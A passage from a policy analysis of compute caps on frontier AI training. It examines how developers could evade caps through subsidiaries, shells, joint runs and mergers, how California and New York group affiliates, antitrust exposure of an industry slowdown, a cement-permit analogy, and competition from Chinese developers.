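Each of these remedies gives new companies a compute allowance, so an established developer can gain by creating subsidiaries that count as new. felipecalerof warns in a footnote that companies could evade company-level caps by splitting into several entities, and that a regulator would have to prevent this or add up compute across related entities. Under a plain firm-specific cap, A gains nothing by founding a subsidiary, since the subsidiary's cap is zero. With a floor of 2 units, ten subsidiaries can use 20 units in total, as much as A's own first-year cap. Under three-year convergence, a single extra subsidiary can use 6.7 units in year 1 and 80 in year 3.

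A per-run ceiling limits the harm from splitting if the regulator tracks each model's total compute, because ten 2-unit models are not equivalent to one 20-unit model. Without that tracking, one subsidiary could train a model with 2 units and pass it to the next for 2 more. California's and New York's rules count the original training run plus later changes "the developer applies" to an existing model. It is less clear whether they would count changes made by a company in the middle of the chain. Under a compute budget, A benefits from splitting even without such a chain, because it can distribute its experiments among the subsidiaries.

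A reserve gives investors a reason to set up shell companies. Suppose investors register four shells alongside D, and the regulator divides the 3 reserved units equally. D's share falls from 3 units to 0.6. If A buys the other 2.4 at $1 billion a unit, the price in the auction example, the owners of each shell receive $600 million for doing little more than filing paperwork. The regulator could ban resale, release allowances only when a run begins and take back any that the entrant doesn't use, but D would then have to rent chips before it knew how much it could train. The owners of a shell could also get around a resale ban by selling the whole company to A, unless the merger rules prevent A from keeping the allowance.

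Developers could also pool their caps in a joint run. If A and B may combine their first-year caps, they can train a 28-unit model, which is larger than A could train alone. The regulator could prevent this by counting the whole run against each participant, which would limit a joint run to B's cap of 8 units. In the measuring year, however, counting the whole run for each participant would inflate their baselines. If A and B had put their 10 and 4 units into one model and each reported 14, their baselines would total 28 units for only 14 units of compute. The regulator could avoid this by dividing the run between them when it sets the baselines. But B's first-year cap of 8 would then stop them from repeating the 14-unit model they had already trained, so using both rules would also obstruct genuine joint projects.

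Training through a cloud provider is easier to cover. Both state laws apply to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a developer that orders a run on someone else's chips is responsible for it. A deal in which A pays a start-up in advance for a licence to a model that the start-up then trains on its own initiative would be harder to cover. A cap might have to count a run against not only whoever starts it but also whoever funds most of it or has exclusive use of the model.

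### How California and New York group related companies

The California and New York laws define an affiliate in the same words, as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final amendments, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, aligned some of New York's key definitions with California's. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

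Both laws add up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, but the definition of a frontier developer refers only to the person who trained the model or intends to. Under a growth cap with the same wording, a subsidiary of A that had never trained a model could qualify as a new entrant. To prevent this, the law would have to set the baseline at the largest run by the developer or any affiliate, and allow each group only one floor or one claim on the reserve.

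The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, also adds up affiliates' spending on AI development. Its lower tier covers frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. The higher tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because the bill repeats the test every month and looks back three years, a company couldn't escape through one year of low spending. However, its definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly.

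Neither state law defines control, which matters when a cloud company owns, say, 30 per cent of a developer's voting shares. Under California's tobacco licensing law, as published by Public.Law, an investor controls a company if it can vote 25 per cent of any class of the company's voting shares or direct its management, including by contract. Ordinary commercial contracts for goods or non-management services don't count. If a compute cap used this test, the 30 per cent investor would be an affiliate, but a company that only supplied cloud services would not. An investor couldn't safely avoid the rule by stopping at 24 per cent, because a further provision applies to anyone who holds 10 per cent or more of the voting shares. The test could also group too many companies, since an investor with 30 per cent of both A and B would bring two competitors under common control.

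New York's law defines "person" more broadly, to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". That could cover a joint run, or shell companies that work for A but that A owns no part of, if the regulator can prove they are cooperating. California's act does not have its own definition of "person".

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider the same kind of evasion. They propose regulating companies instead of individual models, and give $1 billion a year in spending on frontier AI research as an example of a trigger. A company could divide that spending among several entities, each below the threshold. They point to methods that courts and regulators already use against such schemes. For example, veil piercing lets a court hold owners responsible for their company's obligations, and labour law can treat closely integrated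 companies as a single employer. They expect these methods to work especially well in AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that bad-faith evasion would be obvious. This argument is persuasive for A's own subsidiaries but less so for shells and start-ups, because an entry rule is meant to attract companies that nobody has heard of.

An earlier version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) as introduced that March, would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable in some cases. A court would first have had to find that the companies had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability, and that this would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. A company can usually name another purpose for a subsidiary, such as lower taxes.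 A rule that automatically adds up the compute of all affiliates avoids disputes over that purpose.

New York will require large developers to disclose their owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who has a stake of 5 per cent or more, or who had one in the company or its predecessors in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of at least 50 per cent. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty for failing to file, or to correct false information, as $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, far too little to deter a company from hiding a shell that holds allowances worth $600 million. The 2025 bill capped penalties for breaching the safety and disclosure duties at 5 per cent of what the developer had spent on compute to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15 per cent for later ones. For a developer that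 had spent $2 billion, the first penalty could reach $100 million.

### Who inherits a baseline

When two developers merge, the regulator can add their baselines, keep the larger one or cancel both and treat the merged company as an entrant. With the floor of 2 units, the first-year caps are:

| Merger | Baselines added | Larger baseline kept | Both cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 28 | 20 | 2 |
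| B and C | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| A and D | 20 | 20 | 2 |

Adding the baselines lets A increase its largest permitted run by 40 per cent by buying B. It also makes old records worth buying. C's record of 1 unit would raise A's limit by 2 units in the first year and 8 in the third, even if C had stopped training and dismissed its staff. Keeping only the larger baseline removes A's reason to buy C for its record, though a wealthy entrant might still buy B to get a better starting point. If the regulator cancels both baselines, few developers would merge openly. A could instead license B's models and hire its researchers, and B would keep its baseline as an empty company.

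Whether a merged company should keep the larger of the two baselines or add them together depends on what the cap limits. For a per-run ceiling, keeping the larger baseline makes sense because a merger doesn't change the size of the largest run that either company has completed. For a compute budget, adding the baselines is more natural because the merged company takes over both companies' work.

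The regulator must choose the rule for splits at the same time. Suppose A divides into two companies and they later merge again. If the split divides the baseline, one company gets 7 units and the other 3. If it copies the baseline, each gets 10. The baseline after the second merger is then:

| | Baselines added on merger | Larger baseline kept on merger |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline divided on split | 10 | 7 |
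| Baseline copied on split | 20 | 10 |

A, with a baseline of 10 units, could split in two and then merge again. If splits copy baselines and mergers add them, A can double its baseline through legal work alone, and do it again the next year. If splits divide the baseline and mergers keep only the larger one, A ends up with a smaller baseline because it reorganized. Dividing and then adding returns A to 10, as does copying and then keeping the larger baseline. But copying still lets the two companies each train a 20-unit model while they are separate. The regulator can prevent this by treating them as one developer while they are under common control.

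SpaceX's takeover of xAI shows why the rule can't simply give a merged company the buyer's baseline. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over his AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in February 2026. SpaceX had no known frontier model, while xAI had trained Grok 4 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With only the buyer's baseline, the developer of the largest known model would have started again from zero. Adding the two baselines or keeping the larger one would give 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and so a first-year cap of 10²⁷ FLOP if the cap is twice the baseline. Cancelling both baselines would have left the merged company with the floor. If the floor were 10²⁶ FLOP, that would be a fifth of what xAI had already used to train Grok 4.

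Musk led both companies, so they may have been affiliates before the takeover, depending on how "control" is defined. If so, a rule that gives each group one baseline would have treated them the same way before and after. The takeover gave the AI business access to SpaceX's money, but that money would not have raised a firm-specific cap. When SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic or Google, the training runs on those chips should count towards the renter's baseline, not SpaceX's.

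A developer may also sell a model without selling the company. Under the 2025 version of New York's bill, a buyer that received full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, would have become the "large developer" if the seller kept none of those rights. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* describes the same clause in the version that went to the governor. The final definitions omit the clause, but a large developer must renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes. A transfer clause makes sense for safety duties because the new owner controls the model. If it applied to baselines, D could buy an obsolete model from A just to add the model's training compute to its own record. A regulator that allowed such transfers would have to remove the model's training run from A's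 record.

When a team leaves without a model, the simplest rule is to leave the baseline with the company that paid for the compute. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and under this rule they would have started in D's position, despite their experience with large models. If part of the baseline followed the researchers, their new employer could raise its cap by hiring them, and their old company's cap would fall. But a team that leaves with A's money and plans to sell its company back to A is closer to a subsidiary than to an entrant. New York's ownership list might show the investment if A's stake were at least 5 per cent, but it would not show a private promise to buy the company later.

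## Whether growth caps protect the leading companies

A firm-specific cap would keep Developer D out of the market unless the law made an allowance for it. In autumn 2026, smaller AI companies feared that any slowdown would affect them in much the same way. By late September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all said they supported a slowdown in some form. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* quotes several people who think the leading companies would gain most from one.

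Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Toronto start-up Cohere, objects to a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" because he thinks it would entrench the few labs that lead in compute, money and access to customers. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, objects to an industry-wide freeze. The institute develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates, and he estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A freeze would preserve that gap just as both companies are considering selling shares to the public. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, worries that if the companies that are behind can't compete on quality, they can only sell themselves to a leader or go out of business.

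The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that frontier developers lose money because they have to keep spending on larger training runs, and that a slowdown would let them cut that spending without a more ambitious competitor overtaking them. The article also predicts that new rules would cost more than a small company can afford, and that an agreement with China would weaken competition from cheap Chinese models.

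None of these critics was discussing a particular baseline, but their objections apply to some rules much more than to others.

### Which rules preserve a lead

A freeze on run sizes is a firm-specific cap with a growth factor of 1. With any other growth factor, a firm-specific cap still preserves the ratios between developers' limits, so Bellamy's objection applies to it too. The follower's lag even gets longer. If runs grow fivefold a year, a six-month lag amounts to a factor of about 2.2 in run size. Once everyone's runs only double each year, a follower needs 14 months to grow by that factor. (This treats the whole gap as one of run size. A follower with better methods could still close it.)

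Followers can catch up under a shared cap that starts from the leader's run, so Bellamy's objection doesn't apply as long as his institute can pay for the compute. Frosst's objection still applies in part, because a common limit on run size doesn't give Cohere more money or customers.

Cohere and the institute are from outside the United States, so an American cap might not cover them unless they trained in American data centres. If it didn't cover them, it would hold back only the companies ahead of them. Their complaint makes more sense as an objection to an international agreement.

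Bedoya's point about takeovers depends partly on the merger rule. If merging companies could combine their baselines, a firm-specific cap would give the leader a reason to buy the followers that the cap had kept small.

The financial argument applies to any cap that slows the leader. Suppose A's largest run would have grown from 10 units to 50 without a cap. With a limit of 20, A saves the cost of 30 units, whether the cap is firm-specific or shared. But a shared cap lets B match A in the first year, so A has to spend up to its limit to stay level. Under a firm-specific cap with a fixed baseline, A could skip a year and still have the largest run.

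The cost of compliance has little to do with the baseline, and lawmakers can spare small companies that cost with a size threshold. Such an exemption helps the small firms that The American Conservative is worried about, but the magazine distrusts thresholds too. It compares the one for "frontier" companies to a Depression-era plan by Gerard Swope, then president of General Electric, for trade associations that would keep prices high. His plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees. A better complaint is that the leading companies get to define who counts. China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, compared Amodei's plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. A baseline year can similarly favour companies that had trained a large model by then.

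### Costs of entry and ease of supervision

A cap probably wouldn't restrict most start-ups because, as its supporters can point out, hardly any company can afford frontier training anyway. A company with only enough money for a 1-unit run loses nothing under a cap of 2. But a cap probably would restrict the few start-ups that could challenge the leaders. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later it had completed the largest known training run. Under a firm-specific cap based on 2022 compute, xAI's baseline would have been zero.

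A small number of frontier developers may also be easier to supervise, because it is easier to find enough qualified people to serve as Amodei's embedded evaluators at five companies than at thirty. But supervision also requires a regulator that is willing to punish companies. The American Conservative expects the government to rely on AI for more and more of its work, including military work, until it can't let its suppliers fail. A government with only two suppliers can hardly threaten to shut one down. Fist and colleagues want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

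One can also defend firm-specific caps despite their inequality, because they restrain followers from the start. Someone who fears the rapid spread of very capable models more than the companies that own them may accept the inequality for that reason. The leader still benefits more than its followers, since the caps slow every developer's growth but protect only the leader from being overtaken. Lawmakers could recover some of that benefit by charging for permission to train. The inequality would also matter less if the slowdown lasted two years rather than ten.

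### Entry and exit in American cement

The best evidence on how such rules affect competition comes from simulations of another industry. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2016) models how a carbon price would affect US cement producers under different ways of distributing permits. Cement is expensive to transport by land relative to its value, so a few producers already dominated each region before any regulation, as a few companies do in frontier AI.

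An earlier version, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), sets out the method in detail. It covers 16 regional markets, each with one to five producers. The researchers used data from 1980 to 2006 to estimate demand, production costs and the cost of opening, expanding or closing a plant. In their model, producers decide each year whether to close, whether to change capacity and how much to produce, while outside firms decide whether to enter. The researchers then simulated 30 years with a carbon price. The data included 51 closures but only 12 openings, so their estimates of the cost of entry are based on few cases.

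One study compared auctioning with several other schemes. Under grandfathering, existing producers receive free permits each year for about half of their past emissions. A producer that closes loses its permits, and new plants get none. Under output-based allocation, every plant receives 0.716 permits per tonne of cement clinker it produces.

The effect on a newcomer is easiest to see with two invented plants that each make 850,000 tonnes of clinker a year. The existing plant emits 0.95 tonnes per tonne of clinker. The new one emits 0.81, the study's figure for the most modern technology. If a permit costs $30, their yearly bills under the study's formulas are:

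| | Existing plant | New plant |
|---|---|---|
| Auctioning | $24.2m | $20.7m |
| Grandfathering | $12.1m | $20.7m |
| Output-based allocation | $6.0m | $2.4m |

Under grandfathering, the newcomer pays about 70 per cent more than the existing plant, even though the newcomer is cleaner. Under output-based allocation, it pays less than half as much.

Even so, more producers stayed in the simulated markets under grandfathering than under auctioning. When producers have to pay for all their permits, some close or reduce their capacity, and the survivors can charge more because they face less competition. Free permits give a struggling producer a reason to stay open, since it would lose them by closing. If producers could keep their permits after closing, grandfathering would have the same effect on the industry as auctioning. At low and medium carbon prices, output-based allocation preserved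 the most capacity, because it subsidizes production.

Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* summarizes the published study's findings for society as a whole. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $30 of harm and a permit costs the same, auctioning permits causes a net loss of $18 billion. Producers in a concentrated industry already make too little and charge too much, and the carbon price makes this worse. Carbon leakage adds to the loss. When the harm is below $40 a tonne, all the schemes leave society worse off. Output-based allocation becomes worthwhile above $40, and grandfathering only at $60 or more.

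These results suggest that compute rules favouring existing companies may not always reduce competition. Free allowances for A, B and C help all three survive, while an auction might drive the weaker ones out. But the comparison fits tradable allowances much better than a firm-specific cap on run size, because a new cement plant can buy the permits it doesn't get for free, whereas D has a cap of zero and can't buy a higher one.

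The model also leaves out technical progress and growth in demand, which are the main reasons to want new AI companies. The thresholds of $40 and $60 mean that a loss of competition can be worth accepting if the harm is large enough. Economists have a range of official estimates for the harm done by carbon dioxide, but nobody has anything comparable for the harm done by a FLOP.

### When companies set the limits themselves

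The leading companies could try to agree on baselines without waiting for a law, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare restrictions on output, are illegal per se, so a court doesn't consider whether they had any benefits. For other agreements, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

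A joint promise to slow AI development could count as a restriction on output, and the law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety motive would be unlikely to save it if a court saw it as nothing more. In 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and lost. Holland & Knight thinks a court would treat companies very differently if they jointly invested in safety research while each set its own timetable. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

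The choice of baseline could affect how a court views an agreement. Firm-specific caps would resemble quotas based on past production, which keep each company in the same position relative to the others. A shared cap would allow followers to catch up, but it would still be an agreement to limit what the leaders build. The companies might reply that compute is an input and that they would still compete on methods, price and service.

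Both kinds of cap would also require the companies to show one another, or an intermediary, how much compute they use. The American Conservative compares this disclosure to the published rates that railway cartels once lobbied for, which prevented members from secretly undercutting one another. Compute reports would likewise help enforce an agreement, whether its purpose was safety or profit.

On 18 September 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the call for pacing. They filed the suit in a federal court in Northern California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs say the companies largely reached their agreement on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and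 Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. In the complaint, they also trace the coordination back to the employees' letter of July, according to a fuller version of the report under the same title (Huamani, 2026). They don't object if a company decides to slow down by itself.

To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Public support on the same day is fairly weak evidence of one, since executives can share an opinion without promising each other anything, and Amodei's essay set no limit for the others to accept. Altman's reply that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption may help the plaintiffs more, although he was talking about building confidence in AI safety and didn't mention a common limit.

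The latest known ruling is procedural. SpaceXAI tried to split off from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused the separation. The case was then still a proposed class action.

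If a government set the baselines, the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with one another. They may also lobby together for such a law. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that a group of railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt trucking companies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the AI case also have no problem with companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

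Informal approval from officials does not give companies antitrust immunity, though. In 1940, oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials knew about their scheme, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. In 1943 the Court upheld a California programme that kept raisins off the market to support their price, because the state itself had imposed it. AI companies that adopted a compute cap under the voluntary White House Accord would be closer to the oil companies' position.

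Amodei suggested that the government could stay out of the companies' discussions but issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Such a waiver might not cover a binding agreement on the size of training runs. A law that set the limits would solve that problem, but it wouldn't answer Frosst's or Bellamy's objections. If it used firm-specific baselines, it would preserve the same gaps between companies as a private agreement.

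### Followers beyond the cap's reach

An American cap would not bind developers in China, and some opponents of a slowdown argue that Chinese companies would overtake American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, close to Epoch AI's average of seven months, which is based on public release dates. The author would add about two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while.

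Chinese companies would be further behind American ones if they couldn't learn from the output of American models, adopt methods that have already worked and buy training data after it has become cheaper. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else, and estimates that without it Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind. Much of this estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, which calculated that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months.

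That ratio makes it possible to compare baselines, if we assume that it also applies to the largest training runs. When A's record is 10 units, the leading Chinese developer starts at about 0.6. Suppose that it, B and C can all expand their runs fivefold each year unless a cap stops them, and that American caps double each year:

| Largest run | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
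| Chinese leader, no cap | 0.6 | 3.1 | 15.6 | 78 |
| Developer A, either cap | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Developer B, firm-specific cap | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Developer B, shared cap | 4 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Developer C, firm-specific cap | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Developer C, shared cap | 1 | 5 | 25 | 80 |

A's lead over the Chinese developer shrinks from 16-fold to almost nothing under both rules. The baseline does affect the other American companies, B and C. Under firm-specific caps, the Chinese developer overtakes C in the first year and B early in the third, but under a shared cap it is still slightly behind all three American companies in year 3. The United States would lose its lead sooner under a limit of twice the average American run, because A could train with only 40 units in year 3.

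If the limit followed the largest run to date, the regulator would have to decide whether to count foreign runs. Counting them would raise the American limit whenever a Chinese developer set a record, so the cap could never leave American companies far behind. But the limit would then depend on figures that an American regulator couldn't audit. A Chinese company could loosen the American cap by exaggerating its compute, or keep it tight by hiding a record.

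Fivefold growth is probably too high an estimate for China, which is short of chips. If the compute used in Chinese runs tripled each year, the leading Chinese developer would reach only about 17 units in year 3, and A would still have almost five times as much.

ChinaTalk argues that slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy. It concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead under limits on compute or research methods, but probably not all of it. If American companies instead kept building at full speed and delayed each release by six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might even grow. ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on copying is scarce. Its argument is also somewhat weaker for a shared cap, because having more American companies at the frontier would mean more models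 to copy and more places methods could leak from.

Auctions and output-based allowances would affect foreign competition through prices. In the cement study, auctioning shifted the most emissions to foreign producers, because domestic producers had to pay for every permit. If a tonne of carbon dioxide did $45 of harm, the best carbon tax was $15 in inland markets but only $5 in coastal ones, where imports arrive by ship. AI services reach customers over the internet, so almost every market for them is open to foreign suppliers, as coastal cement markets are.

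An equivalent charge on imported cement raised the best coastal price from $5 to $25. A similar charge on Chinese open-weight models would be hard to impose, since anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Allowances tied to inference would do more to keep customers with American developers, because they make those customers cheaper to serve. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would gain all the revenue American companies lost in a slowdown, even if the American companies had no such help.
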